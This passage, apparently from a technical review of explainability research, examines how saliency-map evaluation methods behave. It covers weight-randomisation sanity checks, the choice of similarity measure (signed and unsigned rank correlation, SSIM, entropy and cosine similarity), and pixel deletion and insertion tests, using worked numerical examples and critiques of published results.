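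A network with random weights can still extract useful features, because its architecture already filters the input. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, cites a finding that a simple linear classifier can reach a test error of 2% on MNIST using features from a small convolutional network with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues accept that a map which depends only on the architecture may be informative about the architecture, but they would restrict it to tasks for which that is enough, which excludes debugging a trained model.

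### How the sign decides the result

Integrated gradients and gradient times input don't clearly pass or fail the test. Randomising the weights leaves the unsigned rank correlation with the original map high, but reduces the signed correlation to about zero.

A pair of four-pixel maps shows how far apart these measures can be. Let the original map be (4, −3, 2, −1) and the new one its negative, (−4, 3, −2, 1). All the evidence for the class has become evidence against it. The signed Spearman correlation is −1, because the order has reversed. Without the signs both maps are (4, 3, 2, 1), and the correlation is +1. The unsigned comparison therefore finds no change between two maps with opposite meanings. (A value of −1 isn't a better pass than 0, though. It means that one map still determines the order of the other, whereas unrelated maps score around 0.)

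Random weights usually make a map's signs unpredictable but leave the sizes partly predictable, rather than reversing the map exactly. In the running example, the trained model is f = 3a + b with a = 1 and b = 5, so gradient times input gives (3, 5) and ranks b first. If we replace the weights 3 and 1 with u and v, two independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0, gradient times input becomes (u, 5v). In absolute terms, b still ranks first unless |u| is more than five times |v|, so the ranking matches the trained model's in about 87% of random models. With the signs kept, b ranks first half the time, as it would by chance. The plain gradient ranks a first in the trained model and does so in half of the random models, with or without signs.

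The 87% is not a fault in gradient times input, because for a linear model its scores are exactly the contributions measured from zero. In most of those random models, b accounts for more of the output because its value is five times larger. Adebayo and colleagues mention the same effect for images. On a random linear model, the gradient gives white noise, while integrated gradients gives a noisy version of the input image. That noisy image correctly shows how much each pixel contributes to the model's output, although they present it as a weakness of integrated gradients.

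The test assumes that a faithful map must change completely when the weights do. This is reasonable for a map of sensitivity, but a correct map of contributions depends partly on the input, which stays the same. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021) traces the failures of integrated gradients on images to this cause, since the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) doesn't depend on the model's parameters. The same applies to gradient times input and DeepLift, while guided backpropagation fails for a different reason, connected with how it modifies the derivatives. Without the factor, integrated gradients measures sensitivity, and its scores no longer add up to the change in output.

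Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake the integrated gradients map of a network trained on shuffled labels for a legitimate one, and this practical warning still holds. If the picture shows only the size of the scores, a viewer sees the outline of a digit whether the network was trained on true or shuffled labels. The viewer can easily take this outline as evidence that the network recognises the digit, which may be wrong even if the scores are right.

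### Black pixels that always score zero

The workshop version used only Spearman correlation, averaged over 200 images for each dataset, and concluded that trained and random networks give visually and quantitatively similar maps. Two Google researchers, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), replied in *A Note About*. They attributed this result to two choices in the analysis: taking absolute values and including pixels that score zero under any weights. Sundararajan was also the first author of the original integrated gradients paper.

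With a black reference input, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of 0 because the pixel's value equals the reference value. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, so two networks' maps of the same image agree exactly on about four-fifths of their entries, regardless of what the networks compute.

How much this raises the rank correlation can be worked out. Suppose a share p of the pixels is zero in both maps, and the other scores are positive and independent of each other. Put the ranks on a scale from 0 to 1, so that their mean is 1/2. Spearman correlation gives tied pixels their average rank, so the zeros all get p/2, which is (1 − p)/2 below the mean. The remaining ranks run evenly from p to 1 and lie p/2 above the mean on average. The covariance between the two sets of ranks is then

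p · ((1 − p)/2)² + (1 − p) · (p/2)² = p(1 − p)/4

The variance of each set of ranks is the same amount plus the spread of the nonzero ranks around their own average, which is (1 − p)³/12. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

ρ = 3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

| Share of pixels that are zero in both maps | Unsigned rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 |

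This is a large-sample calculation, but it agrees with a simulation by Sundararajan and Taly. They compared random positive vectors of 784 entries, the size of an MNIST image, and found a correlation above 0.8 when half the entries were zero in both. With 80% of entries zero, which is typical of MNIST, two maps that shared only those zeros would look almost identical by this measure.

Keeping the signs removes most of the effect. Zeros are the lowest scores in an unsigned map, but in a signed map with equal numbers of positive and negative scores they fall exactly at the mean rank and add nothing to the covariance. The expected correlation is then 0 for any share of zeros below 1. Some correlation remains if both maps have mostly positive scores or both have mostly negative ones. With 80% zeros and three-quarters of the nonzero scores positive in both maps, the same kind of calculation gives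 a signed correlation of about 0.25.

Sundararajan and Taly repeated the cascade with integrated gradients on 50 MNIST images and compared the maps in three ways.

| How the maps are compared | Correlation after randomisation |
| --- | --- |
| Unsigned, all pixels | nearly 1.0 |
| Unsigned, only pixels that are nonzero in the image | about 0.4 |
| Signed, all pixels | 0.0 |

When the black pixels are left out, the unsigned correlation drops sharply as soon as the output layer is randomised, then levels off. It doesn't reach zero because both maps are still multiplied by the same image, so a bright pixel tends to get a large score in both. To measure how much similarity this multiplication produces on its own, Sundararajan and Taly multiplied the images by pairs of random vectors and correlated the results. The average correlation was 0.424, about where the correlation between the trained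 and random networks' maps levels off, so the shared image could explain the remaining similarity even if the gradients had nothing in common.

This makes 0.42, rather than 0, the sensible baseline for an unsigned result in this experiment. The value is specific to MNIST. If every nonzero pixel were equally bright, for instance, multiplying by the image wouldn't change the order of the scores, and the baseline would be 0.

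They also redrew the maps with positive and negative scores in separate colours. As the layers became random, parts of a figure 8 flipped from positive to negative, and the highlights, which had followed whole strokes in the trained network, became disjointed. The sum of the scores also fell, as completeness requires when the output for the original label falls. Rank correlation doesn't measure that change, and scaling every map to the same range of brightness hides it.

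Sundararajan and Taly claim only that the workshop paper hadn't shown the maps to be untrustworthy, not that the maps are trustworthy. Their experiments cover integrated gradients on MNIST, although they expect the same issues to affect other methods and tasks. They also agree that people look at pictures, not numbers, and that more work is needed on how viewers interpret the difference between the two sets of maps.

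The full paper by Adebayo and colleagues, written partly to address these concerns, reports the signed and unsigned correlations side by side and adds the SSIM and HOG comparisons for ImageNet. It also includes an experiment on ImageNet images, much like the multiplication by random vectors, in which the input also dominates the product. The reviewer who doubted the label test wasn't fully convinced and thought the effect held mainly for MNIST. The reviewer thought the underlying problem was that gradient times input gives zero a special role. This makes some sense for MNIST, where black means no stroke, but is hard to justify for photographs, where black is a colour like any other.

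### Comparisons in 2026

Researchers still differ on whether to keep the signs. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares absolute values because "sign conventions may differ between original and randomized attributions". The table gives some of its unsigned rank correlations, averaged over 565 ImageNet images, after all the convolutional and linear layers were randomised. Normalisation layers and a few parts of the vision transformer, ViT-B/16, kept their trained values.

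| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients, black reference input | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.01 | 0.02 | not reported |

The stated reason is weak for gradient-based maps. In any network, trained or random, a positive integrated gradients score means that the pixel's difference from the reference input raised the output for the class. The reason doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the paper takes the largest absolute value across the colour channels, which removes the signs.

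Integrated gradients scores between 0.21 and 0.28 here, far below its score of nearly 1 on MNIST. The two explanations above would lead us to expect this, since photographs have few perfectly black pixels but the method still multiplies both maps by the same image. Comparing the maps of two separately randomised networks would show how much of the remaining similarity comes from the image and the architecture.

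Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-VIEW*, ran that control on a weather-forecasting model. They randomised all its weights at once, using five random seeds, and compared the random models' maps with the trained model's maps and with each other. They used Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves, rather than Spearman correlation, which compares their ranks. A forecast for one place depends mostly on nearby inputs, so most of the roughly 4.8 million scores are almost zero, which they thought would raise the Spearman correlation "in a meaningless way".

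For forecasts during Hurricane Laura in 2020, the trained model's integrated gradients maps were always less similar to the random models' maps than those maps were to each other. Training had therefore changed the maps more than another set of random weights would. Gradient times input also did well, in a wider test on 100 other forecasts. Both methods have a poor reputation on images, but they passed here on a different kind of data with a different measure. Pearson correlation has its own drawback, because a few very large scores can determine the result.

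Keeping the signs doesn't guarantee a low correlation. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) used signed Spearman correlation to test SplitLRP, its method based on layer-wise relevance propagation, after randomising the last three fully connected layers of VGG16. The correlation was about 1.00 and the HOG similarity about 0.99, but SSIM was only about 0.45 to 0.56. Reporting SSIM alone would have suggested that the map changed considerably, although the ranking of its pixels hardly changed.

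The right comparison depends on the map that people will use. If they will see signed scores in two colours, the signed correlation is the relevant test. If they will see a heat map of absolute values, the unsigned correlation is, but it needs a baseline, such as the similarity between two random networks, and it should leave out pixels that must score zero. Even with these adjustments, a contribution map may give a result well above 0 only because of the input's legitimate contribution to the model's output.

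Noise alone can produce a low similarity. Sarpong and Commey call the weight and label randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps whose ranks aren't negatively related, the expected Spearman correlation is lowest when the ranks are uncorrelated, as they are for pure noise.

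## Noise, layer order and task in randomisation tests

SSIM shares this weakness. It is lowest when two maps have nothing in common, so a map that is mostly noise will seem to depend strongly on the model. The randomisation test can also fail a sound map. Such a map may stay similar because randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's computation in place, or because trained and untrained networks should give similar maps on that task.

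### Why noise scores well

SSIM compares two maps one small patch at a time and averages the results. For one pair of patches, its value is

(2μ₁μ₂ + C₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁) · (2σ₁₂ + C₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the means of the patches, σ₁² and σ₂² their variances, and σ₁₂ their covariance. The first fraction compares the brightness of the patches and the second compares their patterns. The constants C₁ and C₂ keep the fractions stable when the denominators are close to zero.

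Binder and colleagues hold the means fixed and consider every pair of patches whose covariance isn't negative. They prove that the expected absolute SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, and that its value there is at most

C₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)

The first fraction can't exceed 1, because 2|μ₁μ₂| is never more than μ₁² + μ₂². The second fraction is smallest when σ₁₂ = 0, which leaves only C₂ in its numerator.

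For maps with values from 0 to 1, a common choice is C₂ = 0.0009. The table shows the second fraction for four pairs of patches.

| Pair of patches | Variance of each | Covariance | Second fraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Related, with a correlation of 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| The same pair after adding independent noise to both | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Unrelated | 0.05 | 0 | 0.009 |
| Unrelated and faint | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.82 |

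Adding noise halves the similarity of the related pair, although the noise contains no information about either model. Pure noise scores about 0.009, which is almost the best possible result in a randomisation test. The last row shows a limit of the theorem. When both patches are nearly flat, C₂ dominates the fraction, so unrelated patches score as similar. Dividing a map by an extreme maximum can easily make patches this flat.

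Switching to another measure doesn't solve the problem. A tester can divide each map by the square root of its second moment and compute the mean squared error between the maps, where a higher value means a larger change. Unrelated maps with means near zero then score about 2, and no pair with the same means and a non-negative covariance can score higher. Binder and colleagues found values close to 2 for the plain gradient and integrated gradients, and took them as a possible sign of noise.

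They suspect noise because the gradients of deep ReLU networks vary so sharply that their statistics resemble those of random noise. The dispute about speckle described earlier is over whether this variation is noise or accurately reflects the network's sensitivity. If it is accurate, the gradient should have a low similarity, because another network has different sharp transitions. The theorem doesn't settle the dispute, but it shows that the test gives the same result in both cases, so a low similarity isn't evidence that one method is more faithful than another.

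Binder and colleagues began with a conflict between randomisation and occlusion tests. On 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0), guided backpropagation did badly under randomisation compared with the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. They then ran an occlusion test, replacing the 30 top-scoring patches, each 8 or 15 pixels wide, with patches from a blurred copy of the image. In this test, guided backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the three gradient methods.

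This conflict doesn't show which test is wrong. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion produces partly implausible images and that its results depend on how one alters the image, but they point out that occlusion at least tests the trained network, whereas the randomisation test examines a network that nobody would use. The plain gradient might also do worse under occlusion because blurring a patch is a large change, while a derivative describes small ones. This explanation is weaker for integrated gradients, which is meant to measure contributions to a large change.

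### What randomising from the top leaves in place

At every step of the cascading test except the last, the network has a trained lower part, φ, followed by a random upper part, g. Binder and colleagues give three reasons why a faithful map should keep some of its structure at these steps.

If φ doesn't depend on a feature, the output can't depend on it either, whatever g is. Suppose the running example had a third input, c, that has no effect on the lower layers' output. The model is still f = 3a + b, and c should score zero before and after any change to the weights 3 and 1. A method that gave c a different random score each time would be wrong, even though its scores would change more.

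Binder and colleagues tested this in a real network by keeping the first 12 layers of VGG-16 and randomising the rest with five different seeds. They made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. Faces, the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick stood out before and after randomisation, while the surface of a lake and the grass scored low in both cases. These uniform surfaces already had low scores in a map of layer 12's own activity, so the trained lower layers had largely filtered them out before the signal reached the random layers.

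Skip connections, the shortcuts in networks such as ResNet that add a layer's input to its output, also preserve information. In the running example, suppose b reaches the output through a shortcut while a passes through a weight of 3. Replacing this weight with a random number u gives f = ua + b and changes gradient times input from (3, 5) to (u, 5), where the 5 is correct for every u. In ResNet-34, Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the output and found that the scores of the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The map hardly changed either. Its small component from the randomised path changed a lot, but the larger component from the shortcut stayed almost the same.

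That experiment randomised only one layer. In a cascade, the output layer is already random, so the network doesn't keep its original class scores in this way, although shortcuts still carry activity up from the lower layers.

The remaining reason applies to any ReLU network: large activations tend to make large contributions even when the weights are random. Suppose a neuron receives two groups of non-negative activations, and every activation in the large group is at least K times every activation in the small group. The weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0. If the large group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the small group's total matches or exceeds it is at most

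1/2 − (1/π) · arctan(K/γ), with γ = √(size of the small group / size of the large group)

For activations five times larger and groups of equal size, this gives a bound of about 0.06. The bound rises if the small group has more members, reaching about 0.18 with ten small activations for every large one. Binder and colleagues estimated the probability from the activations of the same three trained networks and found it to be small in practice.

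The running example, with activations of 1 and 5, is the simplest case of this theorem, which explains why b stayed first in the unsigned ranking in about 87% of random models. The other 13% is about twice the theorem's 6% because it includes cases where a's contribution is larger than b's but has the opposite sign. The theorem concerns the sizes of contributions rather than their signs, so it matters most for unsigned comparisons. It is proved only for a single neuron, and for whole networks Binder and colleagues rely on maps like those from VGG-16.

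They suggested that randomising from the input upwards might behave differently, because this destroys the strong features at once. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) compared this order with the usual one on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. In both orders, randomising a single layer reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNet to chance, about 0.1%. The maps changed faster when randomisation started at the input, and the methods differed less from each other. Guided backpropagation maps, which had seemed almost unaffected in the usual order, changed noticeably. The ranking of the methods shifted only slightly.

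Low accuracy therefore does not guarantee that the network's computation has changed enough for a faithful map to look different. A network can misclassify objects while its lower layers still detect them.

However, layer order can't explain every failure. Both orders end with a network whose weights are all random, so no trained layer is left to preserve anything. Even then, guided backpropagation gave virtually the same map of the bone X-ray. Defending the method against this result requires a different argument, for instance that a random network's architecture responds to the same edges.

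Binder and colleagues conclude that testers should use randomisation only to check whether a map changes at all, not to rank the methods that pass. They accept the original premise that changing a model's parameters should change its explanations. They also propose measuring change only at features the lower layers respond to, and leaving out the part of the map that passes through skip connections. Both refinements would have to be adapted to each architecture, so the test would lose much of its simplicity.

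When the randomisation test is used as a pass-or-fail test, it is unclear how much a map must change to pass. If any change counts, the test excludes very little. Hedström and colleagues found that every method they tried changed to some degree, so all of them would pass, including guided backpropagation. A map of random numbers would pass too. The weather-forecasting study compared two random models with each other, as well as a trained model with a random one, which gives a more useful threshold.

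### When a random network should give a similar map

An MNIST image contains only a digit on a black background, so a faithful map of a good classifier should highlight the digit. If a random network also responds mainly to the strokes, a faithful map of that network should highlight the digit too. The two maps would then look alike because of the images, not because of a fault in the method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) make this objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and extend it to ImageNet, where most photographs show one centred object.

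They express it in the language of causal inference. The task determines what the trained network learns, and it also determines which images the tester uses. They call this confounding, meaning that a common cause lies behind both the model and the image, and they correct for it by averaging over tasks:

Σₜ P(t | x) · [map of x for a network trained on task t − map of x for a random network]

Here P(t | x) is the probability that image x came from task t. The original test uses only one task. A method is insensitive to the model only if the difference is close to zero on other tasks too.

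"Confounding" may not be quite the right word. The tester deliberately replaces the weights and keeps the image fixed, so no hidden cause determines which model is paired with which image. It would be more accurate to say that the size of the effect depends on the task. Either way, a result on MNIST may not apply to other tasks.

Yona and Greenfeld built three tasks for which a trained and a random network should give different maps, and compared guided backpropagation with the plain gradient.

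- **Half-digits.** They deleted half of the digit in about half of the MNIST images and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete. For ordinary, complete digits, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for this network and a random one.
- **Added shapes.** They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, each with 99% accuracy. Both methods highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.
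- **Paired images.** They placed two small photographs side by side, one from a group of five classes such as espresso and banana, and the other from a second group such as baboon and payphone. The correct label was always the class from the first group. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to an accuracy of about 77%. In a picture of an espresso and a baboon, the maps for this network highlighted only the espresso, while those for a random network, and for a pretrained one without the fine-tuning, highlighted both.

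Guided backpropagation passed on all three tasks, so it does not ignore the model's parameters altogether, which was the strongest reading of its earlier failure. One clear counterexample is enough to show this, but the evidence for anything more is thin because it consists mainly of example maps rather than similarity scores over many images. The tasks are also easy in one respect, since a map passes if it moves from one large object to another. A developer who wants to know whether a network recognises a bird by its beak or its wing needs a method that responds to much smaller differences.

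Yona and Greenfeld claim only that this test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation, not that guided backpropagation is a good method. The earlier practical warning still holds for ordinary images, where a guided backpropagation map shows users little about what the model learned in training.

### Averaging before the comparison

Hedström and colleagues propose two repairs. One of them, the smooth variant, is meant to stop noisy methods from benefiting. It adds noise to the input N times, makes a map each time, and compares the averages:

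similarity( (1/N) · Σₖ eₖ , (1/N) · Σₖ êₖ )

where eₖ is the trained network's map of the k-th noisy copy and êₖ is the randomised network's map. They tried N = 1, 20, 50 and 300, and recommend 50 because the results changed little beyond that.

Averaging raised the SSIM of the gradient-based methods most, as one would expect if noise had been lowering it. The SSIM of guided backpropagation and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation barely changed. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

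The direction of these reductions supports Binder and colleagues, but they are only about a tenth, so most of the gap remains. Either this kind of averaging removes only a small part of the noise, or the methods differ for other reasons.

The smooth variant also adds preprocessing. It averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, so a test of the plain gradient becomes a test of SmoothGrad and no longer describes the map that a user of the plain gradient would see. Hedström and colleagues make a similar point, noting that noisiness may be a real property of a method and that removing it could give unrepresentative results. When the method being tested is SmoothGrad, the variant smooths its map a second time.

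Averaging signed scores shrinks independent noise towards zero, but taking absolute values before averaging prevents this. If the noise at a pixel has a standard deviation of s, its average absolute value approaches about 0.8s as more copies are averaged. Where noise dominates both maps, they therefore approach the same flat grey, and their similarity rises for a reason unrelated to the models.

### Measuring complexity instead of similarity

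The efficient variant doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures the complexity of each map and calculates the relative increase after randomising every weight:

(ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

To compute the complexity ξ, Hedström and colleagues sort a map's scores into B bins, 100 in their experiments, and take the entropy of the resulting histogram:

ξ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. Entropy is 0 if all the scores fall into one bin and log B, about 4.6 for 100 bins, if they spread evenly. A positive result means that the map became more complex, which counts as a pass. The variant needs only two maps per image, keeps the signs and avoids the question of layer order.

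The test depends on the assumption that a random network should have a more complex map than a trained one. Hedström and colleagues argue that a random network spreads its probability more evenly over the classes, so a faithful map of it should be less informative and have higher entropy. But uncertainty about the class doesn't imply any particular distribution of pixel scores for one class.

The assumption can fail in simple cases. The maps (4, −3, 2, −1) and (−4, 3, −2, 1) have opposite meanings but the same entropy, so replacing one with the other counts as no change. Moving all the highlights from the cat to the grass also leaves the entropy unchanged, because a histogram ignores where the pixels are. If randomisation makes Grad-CAM's weighted sum negative everywhere, its final ReLU produces a blank map with an entropy of 0. This gives the worst possible result, −1, even though the map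 has changed completely.

The input can also limit the entropy. On an MNIST image that is 80% black, gradient times input gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the model. Even if the other scores are spread evenly over the remaining 99 bins, the entropy is only about 1.4. Hedström and colleagues report that no method reached the limit of complete randomness, which in their view would indicate perfect faithfulness, but a correct contribution map can fall short of that limit.

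Their results don't consistently support the assumption either. They added a random map as a control. Its entropy is close to the maximum before and after randomisation, so its expected result is about 0. The control ranked lower than in the original test, which is an improvement, but it didn't always come last. Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation ranked below it in some settings, by small margins. In those cases, the methods' maps became slightly simpler after randomisation or hardly changed in complexity. The test can't show whether the methods or the assumption were at fault.

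The efficient variant also ranks guided backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing one of the best-known findings of the original test. Since no method came first across all the datasets and networks, this reversal is better evidence that the rankings depend on the test than that guided backpropagation is more faithful.

Hedström and colleagues also checked how reliable the three versions of the test are. They disturbed the inputs or the weights, either slightly or severely, and scored each version from 0 to 1. A reliable test should give stable results under slight disturbances and different ones under severe disturbances. The efficient variant scored highest in nine of the 16 combinations of dataset, network and group of methods, and the smooth variant in the other seven. But the differences were often small, and every score lay between 0.52 and 0.74. A test can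 also be reliable without measuring faithfulness, so these scores don't justify a doubtful assumption.

### Similarity measures that disagree

Two papers from 2026 show how much the result can depend on the similarity measure, even for the same pair of maps. Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, built a small vision transformer for medical images that scores each of 196 image patches as part of its prediction. Angelakis randomised all the weights and applied the same measures to this built-in map, which isn't gradient-based, and to several other maps. The table gives averages over 28 images, four from each of seven datasets. Overlap is the share of the top 10% of patches that the two maps have in common, and its chance level is about 0.10.

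| Map | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Top-10% overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

By cosine similarity, the built-in map hardly changed. By overlap, it kept only about two of its top 20 patches, no more than one would expect from two unrelated maps. Cosine similarity is misleading here because the scores are all positive and fairly even. Two unrelated maps whose scores have the same mean and vary by a fraction v around it (their standard deviation divided by their mean) have an expected cosine similarity of about

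1 / (1 + v²)

With v = 0.2, the cosine similarity is already 0.96. Angelakis also concludes that cosine similarity alone is unreliable for smooth, non-negative maps. Subtracting each map's mean first would turn the cosine into a Pearson correlation and remove the effect.

The measures also disagree about which method changed most. Integrated gradients has by far the lowest cosine similarity, but it kept more than twice as many of its top patches as the built-in map did. The patch result doesn't fit Angelakis's description of integrated gradients as the most clearly sensitive to the parameters on all the measures. With only 28 images, the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, but the gap between 0.963 and 0.109 is too large for that.

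*Hidden Monotonicity* gives a similar example for VGG-16 with its last three layers randomised. The two measures that gave different results for SplitLRP also differ on how it compares with other methods.

| Map | Signed rank correlation | SSIM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SplitLRP, layer 7 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Gradient times input | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| DeepLift | 0.27 | 0.72 |

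SplitLRP changed least of the four by rank correlation but most by SSIM. Both results can be right, because SSIM depends on the pixel values and rank correlation only on their order. For example, if four pixels go from 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 to 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, their order stays the same but their brightness and contrast change.

*Hidden Monotonicity* attributes SplitLRP's stability to its design. The method splits the network into two parts with only non-negative weights, and the resulting values grow so large on the way back to the input that changes in the last layers make little difference. The arguments of Binder and colleagues also give reason to expect some similarity, since the lower layers kept their trained weights, but not near-perfect similarity.

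The paper cites their criticism and calls the test a complementary check. But it also treats the low similarities of a related method, SplitCAM, as evidence of an "exceptionally strong dependence on the learned weights". This is the kind of ranking Binder and colleagues warn against, and only the SSIM results support it. SplitCAM's SSIM values, from 0.15 to 0.32, are lower than those of all the established methods in the comparison. Its rank correlations range from 0.10 to 0.73, while those of integrated gradients and gradient times input are at or near the bottom of that range.

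Randomisation tests conflict with removal tests here too. When the researchers replaced the top-scoring 20% of pixels with the image's mean colour and added up the fall in the class score, SplitLRP at layer 7 scored 2.29, integrated gradients 1.85 and a random map 1.59, where higher is better. The comparison somewhat favours SplitLRP, because the researchers chose its layer partly by its results on this test, using 50 other images, and made no such choice for integrated gradients. Even so, anyone who first eliminated methods by their rank correlation after randomisation would have discarded SplitLRP without learning how well it did on the trained network.

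## Deleting and restoring pixels, and the choice of replacement value

A removal test changes the image while keeping the trained network fixed. If the pixels with the highest scores matter most, removing them should quickly lower the output. But an image network needs a value for every pixel, so removed pixels must be replaced with something, such as black, grey, random noise or a blurred version of the original pixels. The replacement value determines which property of the model the test measures. It can also make the image so unlike the training data that the network's response is weak evidence of how it processes the original image.

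### How deletion and insertion work

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended an earlier test for binary images to colour photographs. They replaced patches of 9 by 9 pixels one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring patch, and recorded the class score f after each step. Their measure is the average fall in the score:

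(1/(L + 1)) · Σₖ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)]

where x₀ is the original image, xₖ is the image with k patches replaced, and k runs from 0 to L. A better map gives a larger value.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the two tests that most researchers now use, deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels from the original image, from highest score to lowest. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. Both tests plot the probability of the class against the share of pixels changed and take the area under the curve. A good map has a small deletion area and a large insertion area.

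| Choice | Samek and colleagues | Petsiuk and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removed at each step | one 9 by 9 patch | a fixed number of pixels |
| Replacement | uniform random values | zero for deletion, a blurred copy for insertion |
| Share of the image changed | the first 15.7% | all of it |
| Output recorded | class score | class probability |
| Class scored | the predicted class | the predicted class (on ImageNet) |

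Petsiuk and colleagues restored pixels onto a blurred background because a plain one gives the restored region sharp edges, and its shape can then mislead the network. An oval region, for instance, may look like a balloon. They did not use blurring for deletion because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings, so the probability barely falls.

Samek and colleagues tested three methods on 5,040 images from each of three datasets, with a random order of patches as a control. Layer-wise relevance propagation did best on all three datasets, and the unsigned gradient did worst. On SUN397, following the gradient's order lowered the score less than following the random order. The researchers suggested that the network's derivatives were unreliable on SUN397 because it had been trained on a different dataset. They also acknowledged that a gradient measures something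 slightly different from what their test measures.

### Steps, outputs and classes

*From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) points out that changing single pixels can disturb a network in the way adversarial noise does, while large patches give a coarse curve. The result also depends on how much of the image the test removes. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) includes a deletion test of three methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, in which integrated gradients lowered the output fastest at first but then stalled. The review links this to adversarial examples, which did not affect the other two methods. A test that stopped early would have favoured integrated gradients more than one that covered the whole image.

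The class score and the class probability can move in opposite directions. Suppose the class has a score of 8 and the only other class has 6, which gives a probability of 0.88. Removing a patch that supports the class could lower the scores to 7 and 3, which would raise the probability to 0.98. A third option is to record only whether the predicted label changes. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) does this for language models, removing 5% of the tokens at each step. A larger deletion area is better in this case because it means more labels flipped.

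The tester also has to decide whether to track the model's score for the predicted class or the true one. The two often differ if the model makes many errors, and a map made for one class may do badly in a test that tracks the other.

Even with the same replacement value, there may be no single ranking that is best for both insertion and deletion. For example, a network might recognise a bird by its eyes and beak, adding 5 to the score if at least one eye is visible and 4 if the beak is visible. The full image then scores 9. The best order for insertion is eye, beak, other eye, which gives scores of 0, 5, 9 and 9. The best order for deletion starts with the beak and gives scores of 9, 5, 5 and 0, because removing one eye changes nothing while the other remains.

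Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) state in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* that the insertion area equals 1 minus the deletion area when both tests use the same replacement. But their deletion formula removes the lowest-scoring pixels first. With the usual order, which removes the highest-scoring pixels first, this equality holds for linear models but not in general.

### What the replacement value measures

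In the running example, f = 3a + b with a = 1 and b = 5, the gradient ranks a first and gradient times input ranks b first. Which ranking scores better on a deletion test depends on how the test changes the features.

| Change to each removed feature | Output when a goes first | Output when b goes first | Better order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set to 0 | 8, 5, 0 | 8, 3, 0 | b first |
| Lower by 1 | 8, 5, 4 | 8, 7, 4 | a first |
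| Raise by 0.5 | 8, 9.5, 10 | 8, 8.5, 10 | b first |

When the replacement value is zero, the area under the curve is 4.5 for the gradient and 3.5 for gradient times input, so gradient times input does better. When each feature is instead lowered by 1, the areas are 5.5 for the gradient and 6.5 for gradient times input, so the gradient does better. The model and the maps are the same in both tests, but the ranking reverses because setting features to 0 tests for contribution, while lowering them by equal amounts tests for sensitivity.

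Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove results of this kind for all linear models. If feature i has weight wᵢ and value xᵢ, replacing it with rᵢ lowers the output by

wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ)

regardless of which features the test has already removed. The deletion area is smallest when the features with the largest values of this expression go first. With a replacement value of zero, the best order is therefore that of wᵢxᵢ. Gradient times input gives this order, as do RISE, integrated gradients from zero, and occlusion, which removes one feature at a time and records the fall in output.

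Their second proposition is that adding random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature makes the gradient and SmoothGrad optimal. As stated, this has the wrong sign. Such noise raises a feature by 0.5 on average, so it raises the output wherever the weight is positive. In the last row of the table, the gradient's order puts feature a first and gives the higher curve. In general, removing the features with the largest weights first under this noise gives the largest possible deletion area, but the aim is to minimize it. The proposition becomes correct if the noise lowers the features, for instance with values between −1 and 0. Noise with an average of zero leaves the expected output of a linear model unchanged, so every order gives the same expected curve.

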